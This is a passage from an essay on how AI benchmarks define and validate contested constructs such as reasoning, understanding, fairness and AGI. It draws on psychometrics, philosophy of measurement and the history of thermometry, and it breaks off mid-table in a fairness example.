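Defining a concept can be hard, and several papers from 2026 look at how to help researchers do it. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) tested an existing definition of "erasure" with members of the public. Roughly, the definition covers speech that treats people as more alike than they are, and so disempowers a social group and reinforces a harmful hierarchy. It comes with 12 patterns, such as denying that a group exists or treating two groups as the same. In six two-hour workshops in New York, 23 participants gave their own definitions, sorted examples and then criticized the written definition.

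The participants mostly agreed with the definition of erasure, but they drew some of its boundaries differently. The written patterns include excluding people from something, but participants did not regard "This event is limited to women only" as erasure. They did when the announcement also told trans women to make their own spaces, because this denied that trans women are women.

They also described cases that the definition missed. One participant said it would be erasure if a chatbot wrote 100 love stories and the couple was heterosexual in every one. No single story would match any of the 12 patterns, so a test that checks outputs one at a time would miss it. Others mentioned the failure to credit a culture for what it created, and gave the example of mahjong, which sellers had repackaged for white buyers as an original creation.

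Nguyen and colleagues proposed that the definition include failure to credit cultures. They were less sure about the suggestion that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people by giving others an excuse to ignore them, noting that these labels refer to political or ideological positions rather than marginalized groups. The participants, who leaned liberal, could influence the definition but did not have the final say. They tended to approve of the written version once they saw it. The researchers did not build a test, so the study does not show whether consultation leads to better measurements.

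In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), members of a community help write the definition that an AI judge later uses to assess images of objects from their culture.

In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could draft definitions. They tried this with "hate-based rhetoric" and "digital empathy", using either a single prompt or a group of AI agents that reviewed the literature and simulated a discussion among experts. For comparison, they converted definitions from earlier academic papers into the same format. Two specialists, one for each concept, each spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5. Both were co-authors of the paper but had not helped produce the definitions.

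All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got the lowest score for clarity. For digital empathy, the single-prompt definition scored 4, the agents' definition scored 1, and the converted definition scored 2. The AI drafts were often inconsistent. One listed the characteristics that make a group a possible target of hate, then left some of them out of the categories that annotators would use. Another entry defined race and ethnicity as "references to groups by race and ethnicity".

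The researchers also measured how much different definitions of the same term overlapped. They labelled a set of texts under each definition, then tried to predict one definition's labels from another's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the other labels did not help. The scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.124 to 0.317 for digital empathy. Inconsistent labelling could account for part of the mismatch, but the definitions also divided up the concepts differently. For example, the converted definition of empathy used rating scales where the AI drafts used categories. Two teams could therefore each write down a definition of empathy, as advised, and still measure rather different things.

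### Settling a dispute by decree

Critics can object that a written definition does not resolve the disagreement, because whoever writes it decides the matter for everyone else. The test may then accurately measure the concept as defined, but the results will still be reported using the ordinary word. Suppose a company halves its chatbot's score on a test for demeaning text and announces that the chatbot is "50% less demeaning". If the company's definition does not cover calling disabled people "inspirational", the announcement could be true under that definition even if the chatbot had started doing so twice as often.

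In the review of 445 benchmarks, experts judged that the claims in the results stayed within the scope of the paper's definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in 18, which seems somewhat reassuring. Two reviewers agreed 92.7% of the time, but they would have agreed about 92% of the time if each had said yes to a random 96% of papers, which is about the overall rate. The question was also about what researchers wrote, and readers may never look at the definition.

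Publishing the definition may not be enough. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) discusses greenwashing, in which companies with poor environmental records advertise the few measures on which they do well. Even when the numbers are accurate and the company can explain exactly how it calculated them, people still feel misled, because these are not the measures they care about when they ask whether a company is sustainable.

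Defenders of written definitions can reply that the makers of a test choose a version of the concept whether or not they write it down, and that an unwritten choice is much harder to challenge. The workshop participants could point to the pattern they thought was too broad because they had a list of patterns. A critic of StereoSet would have to work out from the crowdworkers' answers what they had taken a stereotype to be.

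Wallach and colleagues also claim less than the objection assumes. They call their suggestions "not a panacea" and value the framework mainly as a way to state precisely what an instrument measures. This is a good answer to the charge that they are trying to settle the dispute, but it does not help people who see only the headline, or who can read the definition but cannot make the company responsible change it. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI companies and researchers often make these decisions themselves.

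### Choosing a definition by its purpose

A definition is less arbitrary if its author can give reasons for it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp look for such reasons in conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy that evaluates and tries to improve concepts. One example is the International Astronomical Union's redefinition of "planet". Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that people who design a metric should first ask why it is valuable to have the concept, then choose the version that best serves that purpose in their setting, and derive the metric from that version.

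Their main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. One measure of fairness compares how often two groups get loans. Another compares false positive rates, meaning the share of people unable to repay a loan who get one anyway. The bank usually cannot equalize both. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 80 people in group A would repay a loan but only 50 in group B. A bank that could predict this perfectly would make 80 loans to A and 50 to B, and the false positive rate would be zero in both. If it had to make 65 loans to each group, at least 15 of the 50 people in B who could not repay would get loans. The false positive rate would then be at least 30% in B, but could still be zero in A.

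To choose between the measures, Buijsman used the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Simulations suggest that defaulting on a loan can damage people's finances more than being refused one, so a bank that accepts this principle should focus mostly on false positives. In medical diagnosis, missing a disease may be the most harmful mistake, and the same principle would then favour comparing false negatives.

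An institution's purpose can also determine which version of fairness suits it. Health insurance often exists to ensure that everyone can get treatment, which is a reason to charge everyone the same premium. Most car insurance instead spreads the cost of accidents among drivers who face similar risks, so a fair premium can be higher for a riskier group.

This method gives reasons that others can examine, but people may disagree about the purpose too. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the most important purpose of fairness is to guide how people treat each other, and so promote harmony and trust. Someone who thinks fairness means giving people what they deserve, whether or not it promotes harmony, could reject that purpose and any metric based on it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also acknowledge that the argument about loans relies on Rawls's influence and does not defend his theory.

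People may find it easier to agree on a narrower purpose. Customers with different theories of justice could all want a bank to avoid loans that ruin people. An engineer who needs a model that can handle unfamiliar problems could define "reasoning" as success on problems unlike those in its training data. A critic who thinks that no language model reasons could accept this definition for the engineer's purpose, but would still object if the engineer claimed that the model can reason.

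## Constructs defined by a theory and constructs that must exist

The engineer who needs a model for unfamiliar problems can define "reasoning" before building the test. Psychologists who study anxiety or intelligence can rarely do this, because they don't yet know enough about the attribute to define it well. One influential view is that they can work out what a construct means while testing it. A rival view is that the definition matters much less than whether the attribute exists and affects the scores.

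### Meaning from a network of laws

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests were easy to check. For example, an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can compare their scores with their later work. But nobody had an undisputed measure of anxiety to compare with the scores on a new anxiety test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how psychologists could validate such a test without one.

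They start from the idea that scientists make clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws can connect observable things with each other, constructs with observable things, or constructs with other constructs. Together they form a nomological network (*nomos* is Greek for "law"). Anxiety's place in the network defines it, so it needs no separate definition. At least some of the laws must produce testable predictions.

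In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation is 1 when two things rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 when they show no such tendency.) This could mean that the test measures anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking. The scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which would be odd if the test measured ambition. If the current theory of anxiety fits this whole pattern, psychologists can be fairly confident that X measures proneness to anxiety.

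The meaning of a construct can change as researchers test it. A psychologist might build an intelligence test from seven parts and find that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and spotting similarities correlate, while scores on reaction time and two other simple tasks do not. He concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then he finds that scores on a block puzzle, explained entirely in mime, correlate with the same four parts, so he has to revise the concept again. Cronbach and Meehl accept that changing the network redefines the construct, and they ask for fresh data to test each new version.

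On this view validity comes in degrees. The square of the correlation between two variables is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and scores on a creativity test correlate at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of the variation in scores, leaving aside random error, has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with success on a puzzle that takes some creativity, then $0.60^2 = 36\%$ is a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity accounts for. That share would be between 36% and 84%.

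Validation evidence doesn't settle a dispute about what a construct means. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who define aggressiveness differently. One counts only open attacks on other people, and the other also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that public validation is impossible unless the people who use a construct accept substantially the same network of laws defining it.

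A contested concept therefore enters a metric through the laws that the test maker expects to hold. Someone who thinks that understanding includes a grasp of why an answer is right would expect a model that understands to explain its correct answers correctly, while someone who thinks reliable answers are enough would leave that law out. If the test maker has written down the network of laws, they can at least see which law they disagree about. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists use such networks to quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

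### Causes instead of correlations

A psychologist could go through the whole procedure for test X without asking whether proneness to anxiety exists. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) put that question first in *The Concept of Validity*. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Agreement with other tests is at most evidence that these conditions hold.

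Height and weight correlate at about 0.8 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Similarly, if larger language models tended to reason better, a model's number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would correlate with its reasoning ability. Counting parameters would still not measure reasoning, because the count would stay the same if further training ruined the model's ability to reason. A good instrument's readings can also fail to correlate with what it measures. If every rod in a box is exactly one metre long, a ruler's readings cannot correlate with the rods' lengths, because neither varies.

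Realists also object that psychologists' networks are too loose to pick out a single attribute. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, then years of schooling might qualify as intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl knew that the networks were incomplete, and concluded that the constructs were still vague and would become clearer with more research. For a realist the problem is more serious, because if a description fits several attributes, we cannot tell from it which of them the test measures, or whether it measures any.

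Under the network view, researchers compare the scores with other variables, whereas Borsboom and colleagues want them to study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores. For the problem about Tina's sodas, researchers would need to find out what happens in a model between receiving the question and producing "14".

Under realism, a dispute about the meaning of "understanding" does not by itself make a test of understanding invalid. Thermometers worked for a long time while people disagreed about the nature of heat. But a realist who calls the test valid must believe that language models have the attribute it is meant to measure, which many people deny.

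### How scientists found fixed points

It is hard to see how anyone could check the realist's conditions, because we know a quantity only through measures of it. Philosophers call this circle, which the mercury thermometer has already illustrated, the coordination problem. Course notes from NYU on Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) show how much it can matter in practice. They give readings, in degrees, from three thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water:

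| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

An operationalist can accept three kinds of temperature, and someone who agrees with Mach can simply choose a standard. A realist thinks only one of the thermometers can give the true values, and has to explain how we could know which.

In Chang's history, scientists escaped from the circle gradually. They began with the human sense of hot and cold. This sense is unreliable, since lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in ice water, but it was good enough to show that the liquid in a glass tube usually rises as things get hotter. Even with no numbers on the tube, experimenters could see whether an event brought the liquid to the same mark every time. They could therefore look for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, before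 they had a scale.

Some early candidates for a thermometer's fixed points were poor. According to NYU's notes, Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame around 1600, and the Accademia del Cimento in Florence used the most severe cold of winter and the greatest heat of summer. Even boiling water needs care, because air pressure, the vessel and dissolved air all affect its boiling point. A University of Cambridge bibliography lists a 42-page report from 1777 on how best to adjust the fixed points, written by a Royal Society committee that included the chemist Henry Cavendish. Granados Mateo writes that fixity "emerged from disciplined handling of a materially messy world".

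Thermometers still disagreed at temperatures between the fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that did not require knowing the true temperature. An object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should at least agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. This did not prove that air expands evenly, and according to NYU's notes, Regnault's comparisons went only to about 340°C. Later, the theory of gases gave physicists an independent reason to prefer gas thermometers.

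Cronbach and Meehl saw this history as a model for psychology, and called it lifting ourselves "by our bootstraps". People first trust a measure because it roughly agrees with an existing standard, and can later use it to correct that standard. They first trusted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for whatever was holding back his schoolwork or misleading his teachers.

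People's judgments of whether a model has reasoned well could play the role in AI evaluation that the sense of heat played in measuring temperature. A few cases where reasoning is clearly absent could also serve as a lower fixed point. Almost everyone agrees that a program that only looks up stored answers does not reason about sodas, so a test on which it scores well is a bad test of reasoning. Evaluators could also delete the sentence that says how many sodas Tina bought. Reasoning cannot then produce the answer, so a model that still says "14" must have got it some other way.

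An upper fixed point is harder to find. A competent mathematician can reason, but people who doubt that machines reason will not accept that a model with the same score is at the same level, because that is the point in dispute. Two experimenters with different theories of heat could still agree that water was boiling, but nobody has found a comparable event for machine understanding. Laboratories could keep an unchanging copy of a model and compare their results on it. This would help with a problem Perrier describes, which is that AI evaluation has little metrology (the science of measurement standards) and many of its results are not comparable. It would show whether two laboratories run a test in the same way, but not how much the model reasons.

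### Reasoning as a place in a theory of human abilities

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the network view suits current research on language models best. Realism requires evidence that capabilities such as reasoning exist inside a model, which he thinks is very hard to provide. He finds that Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's approach, which examines whether evidence supports each conclusion drawn from a score, gives too little guidance on what a complex construct such as reasoning is. A network defines a construct by its relations, so researchers do not have to prove first that it exists.

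Freiesleben's example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of human mental abilities. The theory has three levels. The lowest level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging whether a syllogism is valid. The middle level contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, $g$, which accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one capability to do well on others. Psychologists disagree about whether $g$ is a real thing, but Freiesleben needs only the correlations between capabilities.

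An AI researcher who adopts this theory would first build a separate benchmark for each task. For sequence continuation, one item might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the correct next number. The items must represent the task well, and the tested models must not have seen them in training. The researcher therefore can't simply reuse published human tests, since their questions may be in the training data. Scores should also agree with those from other benchmarks for the same task, and should predict real outcomes if people will use them for that purpose.

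The researcher then combines the task scores into a score for reasoning. If $s_{mk}$ is model $m$'s score on task $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that task in the theory, with weights that add up to 1, the score is

$$R_m = \sum_k w_k s_{mk}$$

Before the average counts as a measure of reasoning, the researcher also has to compare many models and check that $R$ rises with their working memory scores and is unrelated to their emotional intelligence scores, as the network predicts. If both predictions hold, Freiesleben concludes that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network. He accepts that researchers with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning, so a critic could agree with every correlation and still deny that the benchmark measures what she means by "reasoning".

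He also answers the objection that networks are too loose. A language model can easily take tests of many different constructs, which are difficult to give to the same group of people, and additional tests make it harder for the wrong attribute to fit. But they help only if the theory specifies in advance how the results should be related, because a large table of scores without such predictions doesn't define a construct.

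### When the theory and the scores disagree

The predictions may fail. Some studies suggest that language models can do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which Freiesleben treats as a mismatch with the theory. One such model is weak evidence against the theory, because a positive correlation across many systems allows exceptions. If the two scores were uncorrelated across dozens of models, something would be wrong, but it would be unclear what.

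This is a version of the Duhem–Quine problem. A prediction usually follows from several assumptions together, so its failure shows that at least one of them is false without showing which. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was a poor test of the prediction. In the working-memory example, the test might measure how readily a model copies out long strings of digits, the link between memory and reasoning might not hold for a system that has access to the whole question at every step, or the researchers might have cut off some models' answers.

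*Measurement Without Validity* describes the evaluation of AI agents as a pipeline in which people or programs write the tasks, simulate the world in which the agent acts, and judge the result. If those stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, and the losses are independent, the share left is $0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42$. A disappointingly low correlation could be due to any of the three stages.

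Freiesleben recommends that researchers usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design in machine learning is still immature. That is sensible for a badly made test, but researchers who always blamed the benchmark would keep rewriting it until the models looked like people, and could never discover that the human theory does not apply to the models. Cronbach and Meehl would compare the independent evidence for the theory and for the test. One odd result should not overturn a theory with broad support or a test with a long record of success. The evidence for the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory comes from people, however, so neither the theory nor the benchmark has much independent support when applied to language models.

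Freiesleben admits that it is a serious assumption that relations among human abilities carry over to machines. He defends starting from the human theory partly because of how people use words like "reasoning". When we hear that someone reasons well, we expect her to be good at mathematics and legal problems, and we associate this with a good memory. People will draw the same conclusions about a model, so a benchmark that uses the word "reasoning" should test whether those conclusions are true.

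This is a good reason to use the human network to check how companies describe their models, but a weaker one to think that the network describes how a model's abilities fit together. Freiesleben expects that researchers may eventually need a different network for machines. If they then keep the word "reasoning", its technical meaning will differ from the ordinary one, and customers may again expect a good memory that the model lacks.

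### Looking for the cause inside the model

A realist can object that even a perfect fit would not show what causes the scores. Some companies may have trained their models on more exam questions than others did. If those questions covered both reasoning and working memory, the models trained on more of them would do better on both, and exposure to exam questions would produce the correlation that the human theory predicts.

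Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, systematic correlations will be among its effects, so that a fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. This needs a qualification, which Cronbach and Meehl had already noted. Let $r$ be a model's reasoning and $v$ its tendency to write long answers. One test rewards length, so its score is $r + v$, and another punishes it, so its score is $r - v$. If $r$ and $v$ are independent, the covariance of the two scores is

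$$\mathrm{Cov}(r+v,\; r-v) = \mathrm{Var}(r) - \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

If models differ as much in length as in reasoning, the two tests' scores are uncorrelated, even though both tests respond to reasoning. Researchers who knew about the effect of length could include it in the network and predict the lack of correlation, but those who did not might throw out both tests.

Realists can hope for more direct evidence from interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models. Researchers can change part of a model and see how its answers change, which they can seldom do with a person. If weakening one group of components made a model worse at syllogisms, sequences and planning but left its knowledge of facts intact, that would be evidence that the three abilities have a common cause. Freiesleben finds the results so far too fragmentary, as they mostly concern narrow matters such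 as where Paris is, the Golden Gate Bridge, or how to add numbers. He would be persuaded by a robust connection between internal structures and the behaviour we associate with a complex capability.

Even then, someone would have to say why that structure should be called "reasoning". A realist can answer that we don't need a definition to refer to something. People talked about gold for thousands of years before they knew its atomic structure. They meant whatever the familiar samples were made of, so pyrite was never gold, even though it looked similar. "Reasoning" might similarly refer to whatever goes on in people when they reason, in which case a model either does the same thing or does not.

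Chemists could settle the question about pyrite because they agreed to judge it by its composition. Researchers have no similar agreement about reasoning. One may require only that a model go through the same logical steps as a person, while another may also require that it carry out those steps in a similar way. If a model met only the first requirement, they would still disagree about whether to call what it does "reasoning", because they disagree about which similarities count.

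### Whether there is an amount to measure

The psychologist Joel Michell argued that an attribute can exist, and people can have more or less of it, without its being a quantity. The levels of a quantity have an order, and the differences between them also have sizes. In temperature, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the step from 20 to 30. Michell argued that psychologists usually assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities, although this is an empirical claim that they ought to test.

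The assumption affects rankings. Suppose one model's reasoning gets a grade of 0 in geometry and 9 in algebra, while another gets 4 in both. The first has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. If the grades show only order, we could equally well use their square roots, which keep the same order. The first model then has 0 and 3, the second has 2 and 2, and the second has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. The number of correct answers is a quantity, but equal gains in correct answers are not necessarily equal gains in reasoning.

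There is a way to test the claim using only comparisons of better and worse, which mathematicians call additive conjoint measurement. Assume that performance depends on the sum of a model's ability $a$ and the easiness $e$ of a set of problems. Researchers might find that model 2 does at least as well on set 1 as model 1 does on set 2, and that model 3 does at least as well on set 2 as model 2 does on set 3. In symbols,

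$$a_2 + e_1 \geq a_1 + e_2 \quad \text{and} \quad a_3 + e_2 \geq a_2 + e_3$$

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives $a_3 + e_1 \geq a_1 + e_3$. Model 3 must therefore do at least as well on set 1 as model 1 does on set 3. If it does worse by more than chance can explain, abilities and easiness do not add in this way.

A failure would not prove that the attribute is unreal, or even that it is not a quantity. For example, the answers to "Can you see over a 1.65-metre fence?" and "Do you ever bump your head on door frames?" both depend on height. But short people will say yes to the second question slightly more often than to the first, and people of 1.75 metres will do the opposite, so no single number for easiness fits either question. Realists can also accept that some attributes come in stages. A child either has or has not grasped that pouring water into a taller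 glass leaves the amount unchanged. If understanding were like that, a test could validly show which stage a model had reached, but it would make no sense to report "12% more understanding".

### If nothing inside corresponds to "understanding"

Two models could get the same score on every test in the network. One might answer all the questions with a shared set of processes that some future theory identifies as understanding, while the other might use thousands of unrelated shortcuts, one for each type of question, and contain nothing that corresponds to understanding.

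For Borsboom and colleagues, the second model's score cannot reflect understanding, because the model has none. If no model had any, the test would not be a valid measure of understanding, no matter how well its scores correlated with anything else. The scores might still measure something real, such as how many types of exam question a model has learned to handle. On the realist view, the attribute could consist of processes spread across the whole model, as long as differences in them caused the differences in scores.

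On the network view, the two models would count as equal in understanding if every law in the network concerned behaviour. They could differ if the network included a law about what happens inside them, such as that understanding one topic and understanding a closely related one depend on some of the same processes. Cronbach and Meehl allow such laws. They expected few constructs to be physiological, but they were sympathetic to constructs that are distinct from performance even though performance gives evidence of them. Freiesleben says that a good fit between theory and data partly justifies using psychological words for language models even if no causal structure lies behind the correlations. Without such a structure, a company could still say that its model "understands" contracts as a summary of how it performs, but a customer would be mistaken to think this means that something in the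 model grasps what a contract is.

The two models would probably not stay equal for long, because the one with shortcuts might have none that works on a new type of question. Researchers who hold the network view could add this type of question to their tests and would then see the difference, while realists would say the difference had existed all along.

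## The view that some concepts cannot be separated from values

Disagreement about some contested concepts is partly about values, so research may never show what a test of them measures, though supporters of the network view and realists both expect that it eventually will. For example, two people may disagree about whether a hiring program is fair because one cares most about choosing the best candidates and the other about giving every group the same chance of a job. Neither more data nor a written definition will settle that disagreement. Some philosophers think that deciding what counts as harm or intelligence is also partly deciding what is good or bad, so nobody can measure either one without taking a position on values.

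### Gallie's endless disputes

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), Gallie compares two remarks about a picture. If someone says it is painted in oils, a critic may reply that it is tempera, but both know what oil paint is. If someone says it is a work of art, the two may disagree about how to use the term "work of art" itself.

Gallie imagines a game rather like skittles to explain how such a dispute can go on for ever without being a muddle. Each team has its own style, such as bowling fast or relying on direction or spin. There are no points or judges, and each team's supporters call their own team "the champions", meaning the team that plays the game best. The largest group can get its team hailed as champions for the time being, but the others are not persuaded and keep trying to win people over.

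"The champions" is essentially contested because it meets these conditions:

- It is "appraisive": calling a team the champions credits it with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
- People can rank the parts in different orders of importance, and no ranking is absurd from the outset.
- The achievement is "open", meaning that it can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
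- Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.

Gallie adds two conditions to distinguish a real contest from a confusion, since a critic might object that supporters of fast bowling and supporters of straight bowling are simply talking about different activities. All sides must accept the authority of the same original example, such as an admired team of the past, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to preserve or develop what was good in it.

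Democracy is one of Gallie's real examples. Some people think it is mainly the power of the majority to choose and remove governments. Others put equal access to political office first, and others the active participation of citizens at every level. All of them can claim descent from the same long tradition of revolts against inequality. Gallie thinks each side can offer "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", but that no argument can settle the dispute. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, finds the same pattern in medicine, where people disagree about whether professionalism is more a matter of autonomy or of accountability, and both camps claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor.

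Some concepts in AI evaluation fit these conditions better than others. Fairness fits well, and Gallie discusses social justice, which some people understand as rewarding merit and others as securing a decent life for everyone who cooperates. Human beings are an obvious original example of intelligence. Harm is not an achievement, so the contested concept would have to be something like harmlessness, and it is unclear what original example everyone would accept.

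It is also doubtful that contestedness is a property of concepts. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie and his critics, concludes that attempts to prove that such concepts exist have arguably failed. Pennanen looks for the source of these disputes in how people use a concept when trying to persuade each other. If that is right, "fairness" may be contested in a parliament but cause no trouble between two engineers checking a program's error rates.

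### Empirical claims with a value inside

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick" for concepts such as courage and kindness, which both describe and evaluate. Thin concepts such as "good" and "right" evaluate a thing without describing it in much detail. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) gives the example of "open-minded", which describes how a person tends to respond to new evidence and also praises her for it. A concept can be thick without being contested if people agree on what deserves the praise.

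Philosophers have argued for decades about how the two sides of a thick concept are related. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, tries to avoid that argument and asks what happens when scientists use such a concept as a variable. She calls the result a mixed claim. A claim is mixed if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation.
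2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment about what that variable is. (A prudential judgment is about what is good for a person.)

One of her examples is the finding that people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being. Psychologists understand well-being in three main ways, as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as functioning well, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. If commuters were in a worse mood than other people but more satisfied with their lives, because commuting gave them access to better jobs, they would have lower well-being on the first account and higher well-being on the second. We could not choose between these accounts by running a larger survey, since both results would be true.

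A psychologist who hands out the standard questionnaire relies on a value judgment, even if she has never thought about it, because the founders of her research programme made one when they chose the questions.

Alexandrova distinguishes this role of values from others they have in science. Values also influence which topics scientists study and how they treat their subjects, and they can influence how much evidence scientists demand. For example, fairly weak evidence that a drug may cause heart attacks might be enough to act on. Even if scientists removed values from all these decisions, the claim about commuting would still presuppose a standard of well-being. In AI, the claim that a new training method halves the number of harmful replies is mixed in the same way, because it presupposes a standard of harm.

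In 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick similarly argued that the name of the construct a test measures carries values, and that validating an interpretation of the scores requires examining those values as well as the statistics. Suppose a test counts how often a chatbot declines to answer medical questions. Its makers could call the result "caution" or "unhelpfulness". The counts and their correlations with other tests would be the same, but readers would want a high score for caution and a low score for unhelpfulness. On Messick's view, the makers would have to defend their choice of name as part of validating the test.

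According to *Is Well-being a Number?*, an essay on the philosophy of measurement, psychometricians mostly check well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour. They regard philosophical argument about well-being as unscientific, so nobody examines the value judgments.

### Intelligence as a term of praise

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that intelligence is a thick concept and AI benchmarks therefore have the same difficulties as IQ tests. Some psychologists have tried to avoid these difficulties by studying only the general factor, $g$. This does not help with narrower abilities such as working memory, because the number and content of those abilities vary with the tasks a researcher includes. Psychologists also defend IQ tests by pointing out that scores predict health, education and success at work, but these outcomes matter because people value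 them.

The makers of AI benchmarks face similar choices. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, averages the scores on its tasks to measure progress toward "general-purpose language understanding". Weighting the tasks equally is a judgment about how much each one matters. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* is more open about such judgments. It calls its tasks and metrics "complex and contested social constructs", includes a test of detecting toxic language, and reports several metrics so that readers can see the trade-offs.

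Benchmarks can also be self-fulfilling. If a school puts children with low IQ scores into classes with fewer resources, the children may do worse on later tests, which makes the first scores look more accurate than they were. Similarly, benchmarks that suit neural networks attract money and researchers to neural networks. Nobody knows how well other methods would do with the same investment.

Much of this, however, concerns how values direct research, which Alexandrova distinguishes from mixed claims. Researchers may choose to test image recognition instead of robot movement because of their values, and still report a result that presupposes no value judgment. Similarly, a benchmark's effect on later funding is not part of what its scores mean. The argument is stronger for a combined score with a name like "intelligence", because the choice and weighting of tasks determine what the word stands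 for.

The same is true of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a common name for AI that rivals human intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compare definitions of AGI in *Unsocial Intelligence*. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who prefer the term "artificial capable intelligence", would test whether a system can turn \$100,000 into \$1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. A trading program might pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test but fail Wozniak's.

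Morris and colleagues looked for a more neutral definition in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which aims to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best language for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risks, and that people first have to decide which risks matter most. Morris and colleagues also leave physical tasks out of their framework without explaining why. They reject the money-making test partly because it might introduce alignment risks (roughly, the danger that a system will pursue goals its designers did not intend), and this is a judgment about what is worth avoiding.

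Gallie's critic could object here too that doing paid work, making a profit and making coffee are different abilities, and that if each had its own name there might be nothing left to argue about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that "AGI" also names a goal. People who dispute the definition are arguing about what researchers should try to build, and separate names would not end that argument. But someone who only wants to know what a system can do could use the separate names and ignore the dispute over goals.

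### Definitions of fairness that exclude one another

The bank in the loan example could not satisfy two measures of fairness at once, and a simple identity proves that other measures conflict too. Imagine a program that labels each defendant in a criminal court as a high or low risk of reoffending. Four quantities describe how it performs on a group of people:

- The base rate, $p$, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
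- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program labels high-risk.

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the program correctly labels $pN(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of them high-risk. By the definition of PPV, there are $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong high-risk labels for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk. Dividing that by $(1-p)N$, the number who do not reoffend, gives

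$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017 in a study of programs that predict reoffending, and Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, use it as one of their main examples. It means that if two groups have different base rates, a program with the same PPV and FNR in both must have different false positive rates. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each:

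| | Group A | Group B |
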